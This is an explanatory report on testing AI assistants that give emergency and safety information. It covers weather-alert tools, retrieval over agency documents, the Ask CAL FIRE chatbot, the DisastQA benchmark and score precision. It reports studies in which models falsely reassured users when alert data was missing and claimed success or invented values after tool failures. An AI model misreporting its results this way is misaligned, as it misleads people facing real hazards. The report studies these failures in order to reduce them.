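With the alert data and a neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm on 87.5% of quiet days, almost as often as the versions that couldn't see alerts. But 27 of those 28 alarms were rated "minor," which on an ordinary day may mean only a reminder to carry water. At the stricter threshold, the version with alerts raised one alarm in 32 and the versions without them raised 15. Access to alerts therefore reduced serious errors in both directions.

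One sentence in Stormwise's prompt tells the model that if there are no active alerts, it should say so plainly and briefly and not invent urgency. Fadurudeen tested this sentence in an experiment with a preregistered hypothesis. Adding it to the neutral prompt cut alarms of any kind on quiet days from 28 of 32 to 10. Removing it from the full prompt raised them only from 0 to 1.

The sentence greatly reduces false alarms in a sparse prompt but has little effect in the full one, so something else in the full version must also reduce them. Fadurudeen has not identified it. It may be the form that the model fills in, because Stormwise's version gave "no active alerts right now" as an example of a main concern and the neutral version didn't. Developers need to explain an empty list of alerts, because without an explanation a model asked for preparedness advice tends to find a hazard to prepare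 for.

### Test messages and failed requests

The National Weather Service regularly broadcasts test messages in the same format as real alerts, with the word "Test" in a status field. An early version of Fadurudeen's set contained ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model correctly treated one of them as a test. The cases were removed from the set, but Stormwise still didn't check the status field when the study ran, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real tsunami warning.

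Four of the study's 585 requests failed, all of them in the full system. One was for Chennai, India, and the other three were for places under alerts, with one flood case in Phoenix and two cases in Los Angeles. The likely cause is Stormwise's limit of 500 tokens per response. When Fadurudeen reran the failed cases, the responses used 439 to 488 tokens, so a slightly longer one would have been cut off before completing the form.

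These three failures are why the full system's row has 66 responses instead of 69. They don't count as false reassurance, but the users would have received no guidance. A limit like this is also most likely to cause failures in complicated situations, where the model has more to write. A tester should report failed requests as a separate figure, because excluding them can make a tool look better than it is.

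### Why an instruction to disclose helped in one study and not in another

When instructed to disclose the missing alerts, the model mentioned the gap in 12 of 69 responses, compared with none without the instruction. But 31 responses still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. That is five more than without the instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. The 31 may also be an undercount, because Fadurudeen put any response that disclosed the gap in a separate category, even if it went on to reassure the user.

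A similar instruction worked much better for Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool fails, such as when a web page times out or an attachment is missing, and showed the failure to six models. They then checked whether each response falsely claimed success. One set of instructions told the models to disclose the problem and claim only what they had observed. Another, the "evidence contract," required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

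| | Ordinary instructions | Told to disclose | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful responses | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The contrast probably isn't due to a quirk of Claude models. When Zhu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5, a newer Claude model than the one in Stormwise, to disclose, its rate of false claims fell from 34.0% to 3.0%.

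A likelier explanation is that the failure was visible to their models. In Fadurudeen's test, the alerts were missing and there was no error message. Most of the false claims in Zhu and colleagues' study came from tasks in which the user demanded a definite answer or asked the model to hide the problem. On neutral requests, the three models they tested first made almost no false claims, even with ordinary instructions. Fadurudeen's requests applied no such pressure, yet more than a third of the responses were falsely reassuring.

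Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the effect of a visible failure more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, and made sure that the tool never returned anything usable. With a prompt like those that companies use, the share of dishonest responses (an invented value or a false excuse) depended on what the tool returned:

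| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK," with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK," with outdated data | 18.6% |
| "OK," with corrupted data | 23.3% |
| "OK," with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The form the model had to complete may also matter. Stormwise's severity scale has no "unknown" value, so a model that couldn't see the alerts still had to choose a level. The evidence contract gave models a place to report the problem. Sethi and colleagues got a similar result with a short instruction to begin every answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED, which cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%.

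The studies also counted different things as errors. Fadurudeen's model had real weather data, so a remark that the sky is clear could be true and still mislead someone whose street will flood tonight. Zhu and colleagues checked for claims that went beyond the evidence, so they would probably have accepted that remark.

Fadurudeen offers no explanation beyond the differences in setting, and nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A direct test would rerun the same 69 alert cases with an explicit "alert lookup failed" message, an "unknown" severity, or both. It should also include cases in which the lookup works. Zhu and colleagues' study had none, so a model that always reported failure would score well on their tasks but be useless during a tornado warning.

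### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

If false alarms cost nothing, a tool could avoid false reassurance by always warning. The usual objection is that people stop listening after too many false alarms, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings, for which the weather service tracks a false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado ÷ all warnings

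The national figure has been about 75%, and researchers disagree about what it does to behavior.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, other things being equal. That fits the idea that false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, but the paper measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings.

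In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real tornado warning, what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, with an estimated drop of about 18% in the odds of acting for each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio. But after accounting for other factors, the researchers found that a county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and almost two-thirds of people rated them as rare. It isn't clear how people could react to a pattern they hadn't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

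A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and the actual false alarm ratio in their counties did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

Evidence on other alerts is thinner. CBS News reports that RAND found people were most likely to opt out of emergency alerts in the states that issued the most Amber Alerts, which concern abducted children. In Texas, 29.5% opted out. The finding concerns the number of alerts, not their accuracy, and the states may differ in other ways. One resident of Carnation, a town that has had repeated false sirens, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether a siren was real. Sutton (2025) notes that emergency managers often complain of "warning fatigue"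 but that researchers have done little to define it.

None of these studies involved an AI assistant. People can't easily replace the county siren, but they can stop opening an app, so an assistant may lose its users' attention faster. The number of quiet days also matters. Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant about the weather and 50 of them are under an official alert. At the rates in Fadurudeen's study, the outcomes would be:

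| Version | Falsely reassured, of 50 under an alert | Wrongly given a moderate or higher alarm, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 19 | 445 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 | 30 |

The rates are rough because they come from small samples. False reassurance is usually much worse than an unnecessary warning because the user may miss the chance to leave. The mixed evidence on tornado warnings supports accepting some false alarms to avoid false reassurance, but not alarming almost half of the people who ask on a quiet day, especially since access to the alerts would reduce both errors.

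### Rules for tools that report live alerts

A tool should distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked." An empty list can mean that no alert is in force, that the feed is down or that the place is outside the agency's area. The software around the model should determine which of these applies and include it in the model's input, since the model reports failures far more reliably when its input includes them. Stormwise already marks foreign cities as unsupported instead of giving the model an empty list.

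| Result of the lookup | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|
| Alert found | Its name, area, issuer and official instructions |
| Lookup worked, no alert | "The National Weather Service had no active alert for Tucson at 3:20 pm" |
| Lookup failed | "I couldn't check for alerts," and where to check |
| Place not covered | The same, with the name of the local authority if the tool knows it |

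The second row names the agency because an absence of weather alerts doesn't rule out a county evacuation order. A test set should include all four situations, and an answer that presents either of the last two as "no alerts" should fail. Sethi and colleagues audited nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for connecting models to tools. None of them gives the model instructions for handling a failed tool, so developers have to add their own.

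Every answer about an alert should show when the tool checked the alert's status. In Hawaii, "a tsunami warning is in force" was correct at 10:35 pm and out of date by 10:40. A user may also scroll back to an answer from an hour ago. If the user asks "Is it still on?" later in the same conversation, the tool should repeat the lookup instead of relying on its earlier reply.

The tool should treat an alert as active until it expires or the issuer ends it, even if no new messages arrive. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center promised messages at least hourly, but 89 minutes passed between its 5:10 pm and 6:39 pm messages while the warning was still in force.

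To filter out test messages, the software only needs to discard any alert whose status is not "Actual" before passing the rest to the model. A tester can check the filter by feeding the tool a saved test message and confirming that the answer doesn't present it as a real alert.

When sources conflict or a lookup fails, the tool should defer to the official source. If a post on X reports a cancellation but the warning center's latest message shows the warning still in force, the answer should follow the center. A tool also shouldn't report a cancellation without a message from the authority that issued the alert. That rule would have blocked Grok's 3:23 pm claim, because no such message existed. Beaty would apply the same principle to platforms, which would put official alerts at the top of relevant searches during an emergency and make an "all clear" as prominent as the original warning.

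When an assistant can't check current warnings, it should give safety advice as well as refer the user to the official source. If someone on a beach asks about a tsunami while the warning feed is down, a good answer would be: "I can't check for warnings right now. If you've heard a siren or an official has told you to leave, go inland or to high ground now, and check the local emergency agency from there."

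## Answers generated from agency documents

The National Weather Service publishes its alerts as a data feed, but most standing advice exists only as web pages and PDFs. An assistant that uses retrieval has to store those documents, find the relevant passage and write an answer from it. Whether this improves its answers depends a lot on which documents it stores.

### How much the documents help

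*Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards* (Samsami and Sayed, 2026) reports a test of three small commercial models on 70 questions for construction inspectors, written from seven documents by OSHA, the Federal Highway Administration and Connecticut's transportation department. Each model answered every question first without documents and then with the five passages a search ranked highest. An automated grader judged 56% to 64% of the answers without documents factually unacceptable. With the passages, that share fell to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

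The first figure includes refusals. For example, all three models sensibly replied that they couldn't answer a question about which engineer's name was on a drawing for a particular Connecticut bridge. Unlike a public chatbot, the models also had a search limited to the document that contained the answer, so the search couldn't return a passage from the wrong one.

The gain varied by document. These are average scores out of 5 for four of the seven:

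| Document | No documents | Five passages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA quiz on fall protection | 3.82 | 4.61 | 4.71 |
| OSHA digest of construction standards | 3.49 | 4.04 | 4.32 |
| Connecticut testing manual (247 pages) | 1.83 | 3.25 | Too long |
| Drawings for one Connecticut bridge | 1.70 | 4.07 | 4.45 |

OSHA's safety material is widely available online, so the models had probably seen much of it in training. The same is true of most household advice, which may explain why SafeMate, an emergency assistant that searches FEMA and CDC documents, scored almost the same as GPT-4o without documents. Jiao and colleagues tested both on 100 preparedness questions. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from supporting documents, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 5. SafeMate averaged 4.74 for correctness, and GPT-4o averaged 4.73.

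SafeMate scored much higher than GPT-4o on groundedness, which measures whether evidence supports the answer (4.12 against 2.80). But GPT-4o had no documents to draw on, so a low score was almost guaranteed. The two systems also ran on different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval. Nobody tried SafeMate in a drill or a real emergency. The scores don't separate out the effect of its second check of each draft, and they don't cover its live weather lookups.

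The paper's sample answer, about a chemical spill, gives sound advice on sheltering indoors. Its source line reads "emergency preparedness guidelines in the knowledge base," which doesn't identify a document that a reader could open. The contents of the knowledge base are also unclear, because the paper lists OSHA as a source in one place and a "Society of Hospital Administrators (SOHA)" in others.

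### Six steps and their failures

Suppose a county builds an assistant from CDC, EPA and OSHA pages. Each step in the process can fail in its own way:

| Step | What can go wrong | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and date documents | A page is missing, or an old copy sits beside the new one | Find the source of every reference answer in the collection and compare it with the agency's site |
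| Cut them into passages | A condition lands in a different passage from its instruction | Read the passages around every "unless," "except" and "however" |
| Search | A similar passage from the wrong document ranks first | Compare the results with the passage that holds the answer |
| Pass the results to the model | The right passage ranks too low to be included | Save the exact text that the model received |
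| Generate the answer | The model drops a condition or adds a claim | Compare each claim with that text |
| Cite | The linked page doesn't support the claim | Open the link and find the supporting sentence |

If each of the six steps worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). The share of good answers could be higher, since a model can often answer a common question from its training when the search fails. A tester who sees only the final answers won't know which step to repair.

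Cosine similarity barely distinguishes a rule that allows 30 days from an amended version that allows 60, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The paper cites a version-tracking system that scored 90% on questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, even search models that were good at finding current passages returned outdated ones more than half the time.

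A model that answers correctly on its own can switch to a wrong answer after reading an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examined such cases and found that using dates to improve the search reduced them, as long as the dates were reliable.

Reliable dates can be difficult to get. A program that recorded only the day it copied each page could list Anchorage's outdated bleach instructions as newer than Ready.gov's current water page. A rule to prefer the newest page would then select the wrong bleach dose. The county needs the date of the advice itself and a note of what replaced it.

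OSHA's rule on emergency action plans requires a written plan, and the next sentence makes an exception for small firms. If the text is split between those sentences, the model may receive the requirement without the exception. Its answer would then be incomplete, even though it cites the correct rule.

The usual way to avoid separating related sentences is to overlap the passages. Samsami and Sayed's passages were up to 700 characters long and shared 300 characters with their neighbors, so any stretch of up to about 300 characters should appear whole in at least one passage. The two OSHA sentences total about 200 characters, so they should stay together. The overlap does not ensure that an exception two paragraphs later appears in the same passage as the rule it qualifies.

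*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) treats splitting documents into passages as relevant to safety, and the assistant's developers made one passage per article by hand. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) describes software for a UN vehicle regulation that follows each passage's cross-references and attaches the clauses and tables they point to. That would help with a question like "Does my shop need an emergency action plan?", because OSHA requires a plan only when another of its standards calls for one. *BifrostRAG* (2025) reports that questions spanning several linked clauses are common in construction safety and overwhelm traditional methods.

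**Searching.** *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) proposes a simple measure for near-identical documents:

mismatch = retrieved passages from the wrong document ÷ all retrieved passages

If a roofer in Oregon asks about smoke and four of the five retrieved passages come from California's rule, the mismatch is 80%. Even when the mismatch is zero, the tester has to check the passages themselves, because the wrong passages from the right document can make answers worse. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports that a model given random articles from the correct statute cited the right provision 37.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% when it had no documents.

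When asked about the bridge drawings, two models named the engineering firm correctly from the retrieved passages, but Gemini replied that the information didn't list the engineer for the second drawing. Samsami and Sayed blame the search for missing the relevant text. But the search they describe depends only on the question and the document, so all three models should have received the same five passages. It seems more likely that the passages included the firm's name and Gemini didn't connect it with that drawing. The two failures need different fixes, and a log of the retrieved text would show which one occurred.

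Giving the model a whole document instead of searching avoids some of these problems, but it raised the average score by only 0.14 points and took about 35 times as much input. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested four features of such systems in every combination and found that checking the finished answer mattered more than tuning the search.

The answer key in the same study had wrong page numbers for four of the five documents. For example, it listed the European definition of personal data on page 33 of the privacy regulation, but a second annotator found it on page 3. Errors like this can make a search look worse than it is, so someone has to check the key against the documents.

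### Ask CAL FIRE

California's forestry and fire department, CAL FIRE, launched a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE on May 9, 2025. Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells chatbots to local governments, built it. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), the chatbot would use the department's website to answer common questions and would offer "near-real-time emergency information." It doesn't transfer anyone to a human, according to CBS News' *Cal Fire debuts a new AI tool for Californians seeking wildfire information*.

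The news organization CalMatters tested the chatbot over the next few weeks. The Markup also ran the report, as *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, dated July 9, 2025. The chatbot correctly identified the active fires and answered basic questions about the department, but it did less well on other questions. The last column is an inference, because an outsider can't see what the search returned.

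| Question | Reply | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| What should be in an "evacuation kit"? | A list of items | None |
| The same for a "go bag," "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" | A link to the preparedness site, in some cases after "I'm not sure" | Search |
| Is the Ranch Fire contained? | 50% as of June 10 (six days later, when CalMatters asked, it was 85%) | Old copy |
| Are there job openings? | None (the state's job site had two) | Old or missing page |
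| Evacuation orders for a fire | Unable to provide them | Missing source |
| Who issues evacuation orders? | Sometimes law enforcement, sometimes that it didn't know | Search or generation |

Two of the three failed names for the kit appeared on the site the chatbot linked to. CalMatters reported that the chatbot generated no incorrect answers. That is true in the sense that it made nothing up, but its reply about jobs was false when a user would have read it. The containment figure at least came with its date, so a careful reader could see that it was old.

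Issac Sanchez, the department's deputy chief of communications, said that he and a team of about four people tested the chatbot before launch by submitting questions they expected the public to ask. After launch, staff read real queries and corrected the answers. The chatbot could not answer "What can you help me with?" in early May, but it could by mid-June. Sanchez told CalMatters that the department's main message to the public was to "be patient."

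Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect an answer about evacuations. If a fire had no evacuation orders, he said, the chatbot should reply that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident." This reply would be false reassurance if the chatbot hadn't checked the current orders.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government use of AI, told CalMatters that an agency should set its performance criteria before it picks a vendor, ideally with an independent body writing the benchmark. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, of the University at Albany, wanted members of the public to try the chatbot before launch. Five colleagues in a fire department are likely to use the same terms, and residents in a pilot might well have used the term "go bag" early on.

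In *CAL Fire AI tool shares real-time data*, an undated local television report by Romo, a CAL FIRE battalion chief says the chatbot gives the evacuation zones affected by a fire and the locations of shelters. But CalMatters found that the chatbot couldn't report evacuation orders. The station didn't publish a test of the chatbot, so the chief may have been describing a later version or how it was meant to work.

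An undated CAL FIRE Instagram post, copied on the site Gondola, still promotes the chatbot for preparedness and active incidents but tells people to follow their county sheriff and local officials for evacuation orders. CAL FIRE's preparedness site now calls its kit page "Create Your Go Bag." In September 2026, CAL FIRE's home page had a map layer for evacuation orders and a table of eight active fires with their containment. These changes don't show that the chatbot would now answer CalMatters' questions correctly, but someone could retest it in ten minutes by asking about all eight fires and comparing the replies with the table.

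### The same question in different words

The "go bag" problem is general. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) reworded thousands of trivia and search questions without changing their meaning. On one set, informal wording cut a standard measure of search success by 40%, from about 0.25 to 0.15. Typos cut it by an average of 18.5% across all sets, and extra politeness by 6.5%. Rewording also worsened the results of retrieval systems more than those of models working alone (22.5% against 10.8% on one set), because search errors carry over into the answer.

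Some tools decide whether to search before answering a question. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026), people rewrote questions in their own words, and in up to 55% of cases at least one rewrite changed whether the tool searched. Spelling errors reduced one model's accuracy on harder questions from 63.4% to 50.6%. The larger model was more accurate but not reliably more consistent.

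Both studies used questions about films and novelists and open models that are now old, so the sizes of these drops probably won't carry over to a current product. But people type badly when they are frightened, so it makes sense to test an emergency tool on badly typed questions too.

A tester can write each question in four or five ways, including slang and typos, and pass the tool only if every version gets an acceptable answer. Ask CAL FIRE scored 25% on CalMatters' four versions of the kit question, but it would have scored 100% if the tester had used only the "evacuation kit" wording. Reading the logs and fixing failures one by one, as the department did, helps only with wordings that people have already tried.

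### Assistants for workplace rules

*How Good Are Chatbots at Summarizing OEHS Regulations?* (Rutkowski, 2024) describes an early test of this approach. The risk scientist Benjamin Roberts and other researchers uploaded OSHA's noise and silica standards to ChatGPT 3.5 and several versions of Meta's Llama, and four reviewers graded the answers on a four-point scale. ChatGPT averaged 3.15 on noise and 3.64 on silica. The Llama versions ranged from 1.67 to 2.86.

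ChatGPT once responded to "how long can employees be exposed to 95 decibels of noise?" with a long reply that never gave a time. The limit is four hours. OSHA allows eight hours at 90 decibels and halves the time for every 5 decibels above that:

hours allowed = 8 ÷ 2^((decibels − 90) ÷ 5)

These models are long obsolete, but the question is still a good test question because the answer is in a table, and software that extracts text from a PDF can scramble the columns.

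Later systems make it easier to see where an answer came from. *A Generative AI-Based Construction Safety Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hou, Walavalkar and Xiao, 2026) describes a tool from Michigan Tech that links its answers to clauses of OSHA's construction standards, which the user can open and read. On 30 questions, it averaged 0.95 for the relevance of the retrieved text, 0.99 for factual accuracy and 0.90 for the relevance of the response. These scores are automated, and an accurate summary of a federal clause can still be the wrong answer in a state with its own rule. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Platform for Construction Education* (Hou, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of a related teaching tool rated it clearer and more dependable than the alternative, and explained things somewhat better afterwards.

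In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot from OSHA rules, federal safety alerts and machine manuals. They tested 24 combinations of search method, model and number of passages given to the model, using 60 questions about a factory robot. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 77% depending on the search method, but it was almost the same with seven passages (68%) as with three (67%).

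The best combination answered 52 of 60 questions correctly (86.66%), and the runner-up answered 50. Choosing the best of 24 combinations by their scores on the same 60 questions favors lucky ones, so the winner's accuracy on new questions is probably a little lower. Eleven experts then compared the top two on ten questions. They chose the answer closer to the reference, but this doesn't establish that either answer was safe to follow. The chatbot takes about ten seconds to reply, and Singh and colleagues say it isn't designed for time-critical actions such as an emergency stop.

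Builders already use tools like these. Construction Dive's *How 3 builders are using AI for safety* reports that the Swedish builder Skanska introduced a "Safety Sidekick" in 2025 that draws on the company's safety manual and OSHA material.

### Serving approved text word for word

A developer can also take the writing away from the model. Experts approve a set of answers in advance, and the software only chooses which one to display. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues for something close to this: a page of vetted answers for emergency supplies, with database feeds for containment and evacuation orders. (It traces the chatbot to Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI, but the department told CalMatters that the two were unconnected.)

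Copying whole paragraphs gives much more control over the answers. The software can't drop a condition such as an "unless" clause, and reviewers see every sentence that a user could receive. When guidance changes, an editor replaces one entry and knows that the old wording is gone. Two people who reach the same entry get the same instructions.

The software still has to choose the right entry. A system that doesn't connect "go bag" with "evacuation kit" will fail on approved text just as it did on generated text. A wrong match can be worse than a vague answer. Someone whose baby is choking could get the approved steps for an adult, including abdominal thrusts, which rescuers shouldn't use on infants. A plain page of headings avoids this by letting people choose the entry themselves, if they have time to read it.

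Fixed text also works poorly when a question has two parts. "What should I pack if my father uses a wheelchair and takes insulin?" might need three entries, and none of them would mention that the insulin has to stay cool while he waits for a ride. Offering a library of 200 answers in the chatbot's 70 languages would also mean that someone has to approve 14,000 texts. Using machine translation without review would lose much of the control that the library was meant to provide.

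Approved wording is most valuable where the steps are few and a changed word could kill someone, as with choking, CPR, generators and bleach. A model is better suited to writing a kit list for a particular household, where a mistake matters less. A developer can combine the two by having the model pick the entry and the software print it unchanged, with any generated remarks clearly separated below it. If no entry matches well, the tool can show the three closest headings and let the user tap one, so the heading of the entry for a choking baby should include the word "baby".

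## What a benchmark can measure, and how large it must be

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. Because every tool gets the same questions, a county can use a benchmark to compare two products, or the same product before and after an update. But a benchmark can only reveal errors that its questions trigger, and a small one can easily miss an error that will reach thousands of users.

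### Where the questions come from

| Source of questions | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real queries | The tool handles what its users ask, in their own words | Rare emergencies hardly appear |
| Experts | It handles the situations the experts thought of | Experts don't write like frightened people |
| Exams and quiz sites | It knows the subject as students learn it | Models may have trained on the answers |
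| Documents | It can recall or find what those documents contain | The documents may contain little safety advice |
| Recorded events, such as past alerts | It would have handled those events | Someone has to have recorded them |

*DisasterQA* (Rawat, 2024), an early benchmark in this field, contains 707 multiple-choice questions taken from public sources such as Quizlet, Scribd and YouTube. Examples include what causes a tsunami and in which phase of disaster management an epidemiologist has the smallest role. Of the five models tested, all now obsolete, GPT-4o did best, with 85.8%.

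Rawat's scoring was flawed because it left out unanswered questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash got its best score, 82%, with a prompt warning that people might die if it answered wrongly, but it failed to answer 73 of the 707 questions. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to about 74%.

Rawat's questions were also online with their answers, so a model could have memorized them in training. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a coding benchmark on which models scored 95.5% on older questions and 83% on unseen ones. Memorization may explain part of that gap, but the newer questions may also have been harder.

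Keeping the questions secret prevents most leakage. The guidance can stay public, because a model that has learned the CDC's advice on bleach should get credit for it. The tester wants to rule out a model that answers one particular question correctly but fails on a similar one. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. A compromise is to give access only to people with a reason to check. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, plan to release their 1,100 dangerous medical queries to qualified researchers on request, although their reason for restricting access is the risk of misuse.

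### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and two people will always agree on the score, so it is practical to ask thousands of them. But a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and implausible wrong answers make guessing easier. One published sample question asks about a precaution for handling a hepatitis test device. The wrong answers are to store it in direct sunlight, throw it in the regular trash without precautions, and use it only outdoors. Most people could choose the right answer, "ensure proper ventilation and wear personal protective equipment", without knowing anything about the device.

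More importantly, people in an emergency don't have four options to choose from. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a tool would mention the fuel in the water unprompted, put the first step first or add a dangerous remark at the end. Free-text questions can show all of this, but someone has to grade the answers. Multiple choice is therefore useful as a quick check after each update, but any claim about the safety of the advice requires free-text testing.

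### DisastQA

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the largest published benchmark on disasters, uses both formats. It has 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 free-text questions, divided equally among eight types of disaster. The researchers started with short search queries, such as "flood evacuation route," and passages that an earlier project had rated highly relevant to them. A language model turned each query into a question that the passage answers. For the multiple-choice questions, it also drafted one right option and three wrong ones. The researchers then rewrote 35% of the multiple-choice questions, 45% of the wrong options, and nearly all of the free-text reference answers.

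They tested 20 models in three settings: with no passage, with the right passage mixed in with four others, and with the right passage alone. The four distractors ranged from highly relevant to irrelevant, and the order was random. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

| Model | No passage | Right passage and four distractors | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.65% |
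| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 95.35% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91.05% | 96.25% | 99.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.65% | 96.25% | 99.65% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.55% | 82.9% | 88.1% |

Adding the distractors lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only three percentage points but raised its number of wrong answers from 7 to 66. A developer who looks only at accuracy could overlook this increase, which affects users. GPT-5.2 still did much better with the mixed passages than from memory, when it got 137 questions wrong. All 20 models did better with these passages than with none.

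The benefit was uneven, however. On the 250 questions about chemical hazards, GPT-5.2 made 12 errors from memory, 1 with the right passage alone, and 12 with the passage and the distractors together.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell least when distractors were added, but it started from a much lower score, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it is the most robust to distractors is misleading. With the distractors, it made 93 errors, against GPT-5.2's 66. When given only the right passage, it scored slightly below a Llama model with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Replies in the wrong format, or disagreement with the answer key, are a more likely explanation than weak reading.

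For the free-text questions, researchers checked by hand how many of the required keypoints each answer covered. They did this for 200 of the 1,000 questions, 25 for each type of disaster.

| Model | No passage | Right passage and four distractors | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |

The reference answers averaged 4.4 keypoints, so even with the right passage GPT-5.2 omitted about one keypoint for every four answers. The same model scored almost perfectly on multiple choice. Coverage fell for two older models when they got the mixed passages, but those results conflict with the paper's breakdown by difficulty and may be mistakes.

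### What a high DisastQA score leaves open

DisastQA counts an answer as correct if the passage supports it. The passages cover disasters broadly, and many give no safety advice. Sample questions cover the causes of acid rain, a vaccine for a virus in farmed shrimp and computer models of suspension bridges in fires. A model could score 99% and still recommend running a generator in a garage. A benchmark for safety advice has to draw its questions from an agreed list of protective instructions.

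Coverage also doesn't measure false claims, so an answer with all four keypoints about a power cut scores 100% even if it also says a generator is safe indoors with a window open.

The three settings help separate a model's knowledge from its reading comprehension, but they don't test searching, because the right passage is always provided. In real use, it's sometimes missing. The prompts for the free-text questions also stated each question's difficulty and set a word limit to match, which no resident would do.

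The answer key limits how finely the test can distinguish between models. When experts independently answered a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they matched the key on 954. The experts may have been wrong on some of the other 46. But GPT-5.2 matched the key more often than the experts did, so the last percentage point may partly measure how well a model guesses what another model wrote from the same passage. Chen and colleagues found that models ranked differently on a general-knowledge benchmark than on DisastQA with the right passage supplied. This is weak evidence that disaster questions need special skills, because 14 of the 20 models scored between 98% and 99.65% on DisastQA, close enough that a few questions can change a model's rank.

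OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but apparently no one has published DisastQA scores for them. We would learn little from their scores in the easiest setting, where Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, already ties with GPT-5.2. Scores can still improve in the settings with distractors or no passage.

### Quiet days, unanswerable questions and other languages

A test made up only of emergencies rewards a tool that always warns, so it also needs controls, which are cases where the right answer is that nothing is wrong. The quiet days in Fadurudeen's weather test were controls. First-aid questions need them too, such as a small bruise or a child who coughs once and carries on eating.

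Unanswerable questions test whether a tool reports that it lacks the information to answer. Examples include the questions about foreign cities in Fadurudeen's test, a question about tonight's shelters when the tool has no shelter data, and a question about a device on which no agency has published advice. Each should be paired with a similar question the tool can answer, such as one about shelters in a county whose list it has, so that a tool can't pass by always replying "I don't know."

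DisastQA is entirely in English, so it can't support any claim about how well a tool answers in Spanish. A tester can translate the questions and compare the two answers to each one to see whether the tool does worse in another language. But showing that critical errors are rare in Spanish takes as many questions as showing it in English. Testing California's wildfire chatbot, which works in 70 languages, with 3,000 questions in each would produce 210,000 answers to grade.

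### How precise a score is

If Chen and colleagues wrote another 2,000 questions in the same way, GPT-5.2 would get a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect. It is a range around the score, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for answers that are either right or wrong:

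standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. GPT-5.2 scored 96.7% on 2,000 questions, which gives a margin of 0.8 points and an interval from 95.9% to 97.5%. The same score on 41 questions would give a margin of 5.5 points and an interval from 91% to 102%. A score above 100% is impossible, but the formula is an approximation that fails when a test is small or a score is close to 100%.

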